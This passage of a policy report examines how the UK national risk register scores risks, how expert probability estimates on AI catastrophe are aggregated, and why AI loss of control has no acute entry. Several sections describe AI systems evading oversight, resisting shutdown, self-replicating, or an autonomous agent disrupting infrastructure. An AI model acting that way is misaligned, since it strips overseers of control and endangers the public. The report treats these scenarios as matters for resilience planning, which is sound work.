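| One bank's payments stop for a day | 20% | £300 million | 4 | 3 |
| Payments fail nationwide for weeks | 3% | £20 billion | 3 | 5 |
| AI seizes critical networks and people cannot regain control | 0.5% | Thousands of deaths | 2 | 5 |

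Any of the three could be the "worst plausible" version, depending on who is writing. A sceptic would stop at the second row because the third has no precedent, while someone who shares the AI Futures Project's timelines might put the third's likelihood at 30 per cent. The register would show only the dot the owner chose, so readers could not tell that the disagreement was about a row that no longer appeared.

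The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method but excludes "extreme or implausible" variations. Human extinction is extreme, so this wording would exclude it even if experts thought it likely.

Climate tipping points, at which a gradual change becomes abrupt or irreversible, have met the same obstacle. Asked how he had considered them for the 2025 register, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Climate Change* (2025) that the register covers acute risks "likely to occur over the next two-five years". The register includes events with a chance below 0.2 per cent, so "likely" can't be right. But the time limit does apply, and it could exclude a danger that most experts expect in ten years, however severe.

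### The influenza plan

The best-documented failure of the method concerned pandemics, which officials had ranked at the top since 2005. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes the briefing that Matt Hancock received when he became health secretary in 2018. Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century, and the worst case at 750,000 deaths. Over five years, 3 per cent a year comes to about 14 per cent, a score of 4. The 2026 register gives the same score to "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, so the estimate of likelihood has held up fairly well.

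The scenarios did much worse. The assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 had only two for human infectious disease. One was pandemic influenza, in which half the population would fall ill, and the other was a new infectious disease, for which the 2019 assessment assumed 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties. The coronavirus pandemic fitted neither, and by January 2023, when the House of Lords (2023) debated the country's preparations, the UK had recorded some 211,000 deaths from Covid-19.

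The figure of 200 came from a new-disease scenario that officials based on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, which killed hundreds of people worldwide but never became a pandemic. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had cautiously advised that an event of that sort was likely, and that "no estimate of likelihood or impact" could be suggested beyond it. The health department still used SARS as the sole basis for its worst case, so planners ended up with a small number even though the experts had declined to guess how bad a new disease could be. The same could easily happen to an AI forecast, because a spreadsheet needs a number even when experts cannot estimate one.

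The Inquiry also found that the two scenarios made opposite assumptions about the government's response. The influenza version left out countermeasures because their effects were hard to predict, while the new-disease version assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Planners focused on coping with influenza deaths and gave little thought to preventing them. An AI score would depend on a similar assumption about whether companies' safeguards work, and owners would need to state that assumption.

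Another finding was that officials had assessed emergencies one at a time and largely ignored the effects of the response. National income fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of a lockdown whose risks no earlier assessment had fully examined. A similar problem might arise with AI if ministers ever had to switch off a system that hospitals and banks relied on.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, replied that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system was meant to build capabilities that responders could adapt quickly, and her unit lacked the staff to develop several pandemic scenarios. The Inquiry accepted that no government can foresee everything, but it rejected the claim that Covid-19 had been unforeseeable, given the earlier coronavirus outbreaks, SARS and MERS. Hammond's argument is a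 good reason to limit the number of scenarios, but a weaker reason for not having a third, for a pandemic caused by something other than influenza.

The adaptable plans may not have existed either, and a high place on the register had not guaranteed readiness. Assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans from health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

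### What the reviewers wanted

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering for the assessment's first outside review. The Academy's report, *Building resilience*, makes 13 recommendations, including writing a range of scenarios for each risk, mapping how risks affect one another, and reviewing fast-changing risks more often. The most radical is that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials often cannot estimate it with much confidence.

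The engineers proposed a different matrix that plots impact against preparedness. Departments would imagine several versions of an event, estimate the harm from each, and assess how ready they were to prevent it, respond and recover. Risks with high impact and low preparedness would come first. The Academy tested this on a flooding scenario with participants from the environment department and the Environment Agency.

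This has appeal for AI because two officials who disagree about the chance of losing control of an AI system could still agree that no department knows how to regain control. The Inquiry endorsed giving less weight to likelihood, as did Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, who pointed out that a very unlikely event with a huge impact will still have that impact if it happens.

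The proposal covers any risk with a "non-zero likelihood", and almost anything qualifies. A government that ignored probability would have to prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, starting with the most severe. The Academy partly concedes this and would keep likelihood as a secondary consideration, particularly for natural hazards and for risks where the response cannot grow quickly. AI loss of control probably belongs in the latter category, because it takes time to train staff and to develop and test ways of shutting systems down. The government would then still have to consider likelihood for the risk that experts find hardest to estimate.

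A House of Lords committee reached a related conclusion in December 2021, although officials had told it that other countries regarded the UK assessment as a "gold standard". Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, argues for more general resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a shock that nobody has listed. One witness, the cyber security professor Tim Watson, warned that preparing too narrowly for listed dangers can weaken this resilience. The committee also heard that the government's new technology-scanning team had no plans to feed its findings into the NSRA, so the team could have spotted an AI danger without the people scoring risks hearing about it.

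Ministers replied in March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, agreeing "with the spirit" of the report.

### Changes since the pandemic

The 2022 NSRA replaced the influenza scenario with a more generic pandemic one and moved chronic risks into a separate process. Officials now add scenarios when a different version of a risk would have substantially different effects or need substantially different planning. Flooding has three entries (coastal, river and surface water), and power failure has two (national and regional).

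These changes answer part of the criticism. The Inquiry called the changes a work in progress and recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases. The 2026 register still has 87 standalone risks and only 8 linked scenarios, so the published entry for most risks uses one scenario, sometimes with a note on variations. Risk owners must now also show how chronic risks, including AI, could cause or worsen emergencies.

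The other main reform was continuous updating. Officials used to redo the whole assessment about every two years, but they now revise individual risks when the evidence changes. The January 2025 register was the first to draw on this process, and its most significant changes were only one-point moves in a few scores, such as the likelihood of disruption to oil trade routes.

The 2026 edition made a much larger correction. It raised the impact score for the failure of water infrastructure from 1, the lowest, to 5, the highest, eighteen months after the 2025 matrix, because further analysis had found far greater effects on essential services. Water supply is an old, well-understood subject with plenty of data. If its score could be that wrong, a first attempt at scoring self-improving AI deserves little trust, however carefully officials follow the method.

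Continuous updating should suit AI better than a fixed cycle, provided that someone notices new evidence and the risk's owner acts on it. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold in eighteen months, the gap between the last two public registers. Officials can rescore the classified assessment between editions, but businesses and local planners who rely on the public register have to wait for the next one.

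## Combining or recording expert disagreement

When expert reviewers give very different probabilities, a risk owner can combine them into one figure or report the disagreement. The UK register plots one likelihood score for most scenarios, so owners have a strong reason to combine them, and the method they use can change the score.

In a hypothetical panel, five experts estimate the chance that an AI failure causes a national emergency within five years at 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 30 per cent. These estimates score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the UK likelihood scale, covering every possible score.

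### Three averages of one panel

The median, or middle answer, is 2 per cent. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 8.5 per cent. The geometric mean multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root, which lands close to the median:

$$\sqrt[5]{0.1\times 0.5\times 2\times 10\times 30}=\sqrt[5]{30}\approx 2.0$$

The median and the geometric mean score 3, while the arithmetic mean scores 4. The three averages also react differently when one expert has a change of heart:

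| Method | Original panel | Lowest answer falls to 0.001% | Highest answer rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% (score 3) | 2% (score 3) | 2% (score 3) |
| Geometric mean | 2.0% (score 3) | 0.8% (score 2) | 2.3% (score 3) |
| Arithmetic mean | 8.5% (score 4) | 8.5% (score 4) | 14.5% (score 4) |

The geometric mean drops a band because a sceptic replaced a very small number with an even smaller one, and few people could justify either. The wording of a question alone can cause such a change. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, surveyed the public about human extinction. Estimates were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages, as a reader pointed out under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An institute staff member thought the effect was probably smaller among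 experts, but nobody had measured it.

The best average depends on why the experts disagree. If they share a broadly correct picture of AI and each makes random errors, the median is a sensible way to cancel the errors out. Suppose instead that their pictures are incompatible, that exactly one expert is right, and that nobody knows which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall probability is

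$$\tfrac{1}{5}(0.1+0.5+2+10+30)\approx 8.5\ \text{per cent}$$

which is the arithmetic mean. If the emergency would cost £10 billion, the expected loss is about £850 million at the arithmetic mean and £200 million at the median. Disputes about self-improving AI look more like a clash of pictures than random error, which favours the arithmetic mean. But the most worried expert supplies 70 per cent of the total. Leave that person off the panel and the mean falls to about 3 per cent, which scores 3.

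On ordinary forecasting questions, the median of a group's forecasts does slightly better than the mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, scores both by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. For superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123. For the public, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. These results are weak evidence about which works better for rare events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 2 per cent scores 0.0004, so an assessor would need a very long list of rare events to tell which forecaster was better.

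A split panel of five experts, one of whom says 30 per cent, can get the same median score as five experts who all say 2 per cent. Ministers should probably react differently to the split panel, and someone ought to ask what the expert at 30 per cent has seen. An uncertainty line on the register's matrix would help by showing that the panel's scores run from 1 to 5, but it would look the same if four of the five experts had clustered at 1 and 5.

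### Questioning experts in rounds

Expert elicitation is a structured method for drawing probability estimates from experts and combining them. One version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts reply anonymously with estimates and reasons. The coordinator then circulates a summary and invites revisions, usually for several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to dominate and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

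In 1963, Dalkey and Helmer described an early experiment in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the true number lay in the narrower range. Experts may converge because they heard good arguments or because they moved towards the group's view.

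*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting methods, reports that researchers have applied the Delphi method to AI in several fields. It also lists the usual weaknesses of expert surveys: results can depend on how questions are worded and who is asked, and respondents can anchor on the first number they see.

Performance-weighted methods give some experts more say than others. In the best-known version, by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions to which the assessor knows the answers. For each quantity they state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which creates four intervals. A well-calibrated expert should find 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers in them. If $s_i$ is the share that actually falls in interval *i*, and $p_i$ is the expected share, the mismatch over *N* questions is

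$$2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The assessor uses the chi-squared distribution to calculate the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being assessed. This probability is the expert's calibration score. The expert's weight is that score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their stated ranges are.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's true answers fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 across the four intervals, which gives a calibration score of about 0.55. The second expert's fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten lie outside ranges that should have contained nine, and the score is about 0.002. The second expert is overconfident and would get almost no weight unless their ranges were far more informative than the first expert's.

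Volcanologists, who used the method during the long eruption on Montserrat, can take test questions from past eruptions. Loss of control of AI has no past cases, so an assessor has to ask about something else, such as AI systems' test scores next year, and assume that experts who forecast those well will also forecast loss of control well.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best available check on that assumption. From June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could earn money for persuading others. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median AI expert saw a 12 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 per cent chance that it would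 cause human extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.1 and 0.38 per cent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

Four months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have searched for evidence that confirmed their views, since nobody would soon check the long-range forecasts. Participants who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Selection probably contributed too. Readers of the announcement noted that 51 per cent of experts dropped out, against 19 per cent of superforecasters. About 42 per cent of experts, but only 9 per cent of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common.

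By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, but that both had been too cautious on AI, superforecasters more so. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same ordering over the next eighteen months, although the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

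AI specialists probably deserve more weight on dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on tests, so test questions can help to choose between competing timelines. The tournament gave almost no such help on harm, because short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Weighting participants by accuracy would therefore have barely changed the estimated risk of catastrophe.

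The median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports pooling. However, it did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it recruited 22 people. Eleven were specialists worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the worried group 31.

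*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release, not to the sceptics' arguments. The two groups could summarise each other's positions well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement.

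The sceptics and the worried group also largely agreed about capability. Sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the worried group 88 per cent, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed over what would follow. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what has often happened to other species after a more intelligent one arrived.

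Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Officials should probably not expect a few more years of testing to settle the argument.

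The gap narrowed most when participants considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. Over the next thousand years, the worried group estimated a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, of at least one severe outcome such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being. Governments plan over two or five years, and the groups differ most over those periods.

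Still, sceptics of this kind would not necessarily keep AI off the register. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, their 0.12 per cent is about 1 in 64,000 a year, which is above the UK's usual inclusion threshold of 1 in 100,000. The worried group's 20 per cent is about 1.4 per cent over five years. On the UK scale, the sceptics would score the likelihood at 1 and the worried group at 3. These figures assume an even spread, which is wrong for people who think the risk is concentrated in the next few decades.

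This low rate of persuasion may be fairly normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now questions a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, which includes superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts, among them computer scientists and economists. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, so a median discards a great deal of information.

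In the panel's latest forecasts, from May and June 2026, the median expert saw a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports these figures beside the median forecast of four leading AI models, which was 0.47 per cent by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050. The models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that nobody yet knows how well this carries over to other kinds of question.

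On the UK scale, 0.3 and 0.47 per cent both score 2, but the score depends heavily on how fast AI advances. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's figure for 2030 is 0.08 per cent (a score of 1) if progress until then is slow, and 1 per cent (on the border between 2 and 3) if it is rapid.

An owner would therefore want to know how likely rapid progress is, but the panel's numbers need careful interpretation. Early results gave the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030 as 23 per cent, although the question had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description when the time came. An expert who was certain that 23 per cent of panellists would choose it should have answered 23, but so should one who saw a 23 per cent chance that all of them would.

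Smaller disasters look much more likely. The median expert put the chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly 15 per cent by 2031, which would score 4, although the forecast covers events anywhere in the world.

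The old division between experts and superforecasters has also shrunk. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is the most important technology of a century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap halved from 0.36 to 0.17 points. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows that superforecasters expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. The groups moved closer without an organised debate, and nine months of AI progress probably did more to bring them together than the earlier months of argument. The shift concerns AI's importance, however, and not whether it will kill people.

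Some prominent people's views remain far from the panel's median. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). An Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). At a constant rate, that is at least 5 per cent over five years, a score of 4. More than half the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). An owner who reported only 0.3 per cent would give a minister little idea of these views.

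### Separating likelihood from confidence

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, prefers to give policymakers both groups' numbers side by side. He added in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "they might both be wrong". Intelligence agencies have reported this way for longer, and they start by separating likelihood from analytic confidence, which a single number combines.

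Analytic confidence is the strength of the evidence behind a likelihood estimate. A 2 per cent estimate for a rail accident might rest on decades of records and deserve high confidence, while the five-expert panel's 2 per cent would deserve very little. The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, ties phrases such as "very unlikely" to percentage ranges, much as the UK yardstick does. It also forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers tend to take "we have low confidence that this is likely" to mean "this is unlikely".

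CSET has proposed going further for AI, arguing that ignorance matters more here than chance. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 (if no unseen face has a star) and at most 4/6 (if they all do). CSET would report both figures, calling the lower one belief and the upper one plausibility. The width of the interval shows how much is unknown. For a disputed AI risk, the interval might be too wide to narrow a minister's choice much, but it would describe the evidence accurately.

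### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a major question. An agency that disagrees can record an alternative view under its own name, with reasons. Recording dissent made little difference in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, even though some of the dissenters turned out to be right.

Analysts wrote the estimate in about three weeks, as Congress prepared to vote on war. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" that Iraq was making an integrated effort to get one. It also doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, shared this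 doubt but agreed that the programme had restarted. Air Force intelligence disputed the claim that Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents.

After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets. The dissents had been recorded, but few people had used them. The government's published version of October 2002 left out the State Department's dissent on the nuclear programme and Air Force intelligence's dissent on drones. It mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not that they included the government's own centrifuge experts. The State Department's doubts about reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa were in an annex of the classified text. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past its five-page summary.

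Dissenting notes also can't warn readers of an error that nobody disputes. In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, agencies stated with high confidence that the country had chemical and biological weapons. None recorded an objection, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Even a careful reader of the estimate would have been misled. A panel on AI might well make the same kind of error if all its officials relied on one company's account of its own systems.

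Later summaries gave disagreement more prominence. The agencies' published judgements on Iran in 2007 included a note that the Energy Department and the council that drafts the estimates had only moderate confidence in one central finding. In August 2021 the agencies published a split on the origin of Covid-19. Four agencies and the council leaned, with low confidence, towards natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency leaned, with moderate confidence, towards a laboratory incident, and analysts at three others could not choose. The summary also listed the kinds of information from China that would help to settle the question. A note on the five-expert panel could likewise state that three experts put the risk at 2 per cent or below and two at 10 per cent or above, that all five have low confidence, and what would change each side's mind. The register could still show a 3, provided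 that the note appeared beside it.

### The International AI Safety Report

The main international attempt to combine or record expert disagreement about AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), which the countries at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), so governments had less reason to bargain over the wording than the US agencies did over Iraq.

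Bengio and colleagues record a wide split over loss of control, with some experts considering it implausible and others finding it likely enough to take seriously, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The conditions for it are clearer. AI would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut it down, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Bengio and colleagues also describe research on AI and jobs as divided, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

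The phrase "some experts" shows readers that there is disagreement, which a single averaged score would hide, but it could mean three people or half the field. A US dissent names the agency and gives its reasons, so a reader can ask whether the objectors are the centrifuge specialists. The institute's panel gives numbers, broken down by group. A risk owner who had only the phrase "views vary widely" could defend any likelihood score from 1 to 5 and would need to question the experts again before choosing one.

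## Where AI appears in the UK register

The UK government has treated AI as a chronic risk in its public risk documents, and officials do not put chronic risks on the register's matrix. AI therefore had no public score for likelihood or impact up to the end of 2026, although officials had begun to count it as a factor that worsens other risks.

### Two registers in 2023

In March 2023 a government white paper on AI regulation proposed a cross-economy register of AI risks, separate from the National Risk Register. In August the government published the *National Risk Register 2023*, whose foreword named AI among the technologies that bring opportunities and "a number of risks". To make the register easier for emergency planners to use, the Cabinet Office kept chronic risks off the scored list and promised a separate process for them.

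The white paper's register is hard to trace after that. In February 2024 ministers said they would consult on it, and they lost office that July. Two years later a minister mentioned an AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which may be the same project, but did not connect it to the white paper.

The January 2025 edition of the national register again referred to AI as a chronic risk. By then the separate process was nearly finished.

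### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science published the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* on 8 July 2025. They consulted officials and outside experts to choose its 26 risks, which range from climate change to skills shortages. The analysis does not assess one of these risks, end-to-end encryption, because officials were still reviewing it.

None of the risks has a likelihood or impact score. Officials argued that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". They gathered published evidence and asked academics and other departments to challenge it. They used existing government scenarios to describe how each risk might develop, and ran workshops where there were none. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

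Listing AI as a chronic risk without scoring it is reasonable, given how far apart expert estimates are. But slow-moving risks can be quantified. Climate change is on the same list, and climate scientists routinely attach probabilities to their projections. Without numbers, nobody can compare a chronic risk with an acute one. A minister can see that a pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, but for AI the register gives four pages of description.

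The analysis also advises organisations that want to run their own workshops to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", on the grounds that the future will most likely be a mix of good and bad. It encourages participants to start with ideas that seem improbable, but a facilitator who followed the advice closely would tend to steer the group away from the outcomes that AI experts argue about most.

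Officials called the analysis a snapshot and plan a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. They can rescore acute risks whenever the evidence changes, but AI goes through this slower process even though it is the subject changing fastest.

### What the AI entry covers

The entry focuses on frontier AI. Its most prominent figure, from a 2023 review, is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would be an 8- to 16-fold increase every year. The abilities the entry describes (generating content, passing exams, making images from text) come from an annex to the Government Office for Science's 2023 paper on frontier AI. The entry does not mention AI agents.

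People were already reporting most of the harms in 2023. They include biased decisions, tampering with training data, disinformation, fraud and easier hacking. Officials also considered jobs. They noted that automation could reduce income tax receipts, but thought businesses might use frontier AI more to assist workers than to replace them.

The entry lists two short-term trajectories. AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust in government, the media and technology companies, and open-source models could help less skilled attackers. It also lists two longer-term uncertainties: how many jobs AI will destroy and create, and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

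The register's AI entry does not mention loss of control. The closest wording is in the definition, which lists "outpacing safety measures" among the challenges of rapid progress, but officials did not develop the point in the evidence or the outlook. A diagram connects AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both, a person uses AI as a tool. The entry also does not discuss uncertainty about how capable AI will become, although most of the other forecasts depend on this.

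This omission is odd because the Government Office for Science, which co-wrote the analysis, had already built AI scenarios around both capability and safety. The first safeguard in the entry is the work of the AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control. The drafters gave no reason, though they may have thought the subject too speculative or better suited to a classified document.

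Other parts of government were more open about the risk of AI escaping human control. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke of future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". In December a technology minister said in a written answer that the possibility "warrants close attention" (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

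### The question in Parliament

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next national register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say whether it would, but replied that the government keeps all the register's risks under review, and that AI was already in the 2025 edition as a chronic risk and in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Jarvis also mentioned the technology department's own AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

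So officials had already written such scenarios, but the public analysis Jarvis cited left them out. A hospital manager or local emergency planner who wanted to prepare for one had nothing official to work from.

Ministers answered several related questions on 5 March. One MP had asked how the technology department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Any risk owner would have to settle both points before writing a scenario. In another reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was preparing for risks that included "the possibility of very rapid progress", a stronger statement than any in the four pages from the previous July.

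### The register of July 2026

The 2026 edition of the register lists 95 risks, up from 89 in 2025, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article by BCI, a professional body for people who keep organisations running in emergencies. Officials added seven risks and removed one, disruption to Russian gas supplies.

The Cabinet Office's guide to the edition describes seven new risks. Its announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), also gives the total as seven but includes a cyberattack on police systems that is not in the guide. The two documents name eight risks between them, so officials probably counted one as a revision of an older entry.

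| New risk | Connection to AI in the guide or the announcement |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | Both: AI makes attackers faster and more numerous |
| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | Announcement only; the guide cites past attacks on the water sector |
| Cyberattack on police systems | Announcement only |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | Guide, under the heading "technology and AI" |
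| Digital resilience failure | Guide, under the same heading; based on the global IT outage of July 2024 |
| Interference in democracy | None |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | None |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | None |

In the three cyberattacks, AI helps a human attacker. Infosecurity Magazine reports that all three have a likelihood of 5–25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths. The two other digital risks are about dependence on fragile systems, and AI is one of many such systems. None of the eight risks is about an AI system causing an emergency that nobody intended.

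The government still classes AI itself as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), published the same day as the register, lists AI under longer-term challenges. It mentions risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and gives deepfakes as an example.

The owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks affect it, which links the two lists. For instance, whoever owns the risk of a cyberattack on a water company has to consider whether AI has made capable attackers more common, and can raise the estimated likelihood of an attack if it has.

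The rule does not cover loss of control, though, because it refers owners to the chronic risks in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which does not include it. An owner who followed the rule exactly would consider hackers with AI tools but would not have to consider an AI agent that disrupted the same water company by itself.

The public list is incomplete, however. According to the guide, officials do not publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas. The classified NSRA could therefore contain a score for a loss-of-control scenario that ministers can see but the public cannot.

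### Whether AI needs an acute entry

The most persuasive argument for a separate entry is the comparison with climate change. Climate change is listed as a chronic risk, but the floods and heatwaves it makes more likely have their own acute entries, with scores, owners and plans. Its chronic listing is not a reason to remove the flood entries. For AI-assisted hacking, both the chronic cause and the acute result are already listed, but neither is listed for loss of control.

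An entry might also lead to different plans, which is one reason officials add a scenario. In a criminal cyberattack, the authorities can trace, negotiate with, deter or arrest someone, but if an AI agent caused the damage by itself, there might be nobody to negotiate with. Responders would need to find where the agent was running, possibly in several countries, and persuade a developer or cloud company to switch it off. They might also have to decide whether to disconnect services that depend on the same model.

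Outside researchers have tried to define loss of control specifically enough to plan for. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) starts from the fact that the term already appears in California's AI safety law and in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The playbook sorts cases by severity and duration. The mildest are deviations, in which a system does something unwanted but limited. Bounded loss of control is serious but recoverable, and strict loss of control is permanent. These grades could help a risk owner, because people who can't agree about strict loss of control might still agree on a scenario for the bounded kind.

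In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the government to set up a system for reporting AI incidents because officials had no central, up-to-date picture of what was going wrong. The proposal was not about the register, but a risk's owner would need evidence from such a system to score its entry properly.

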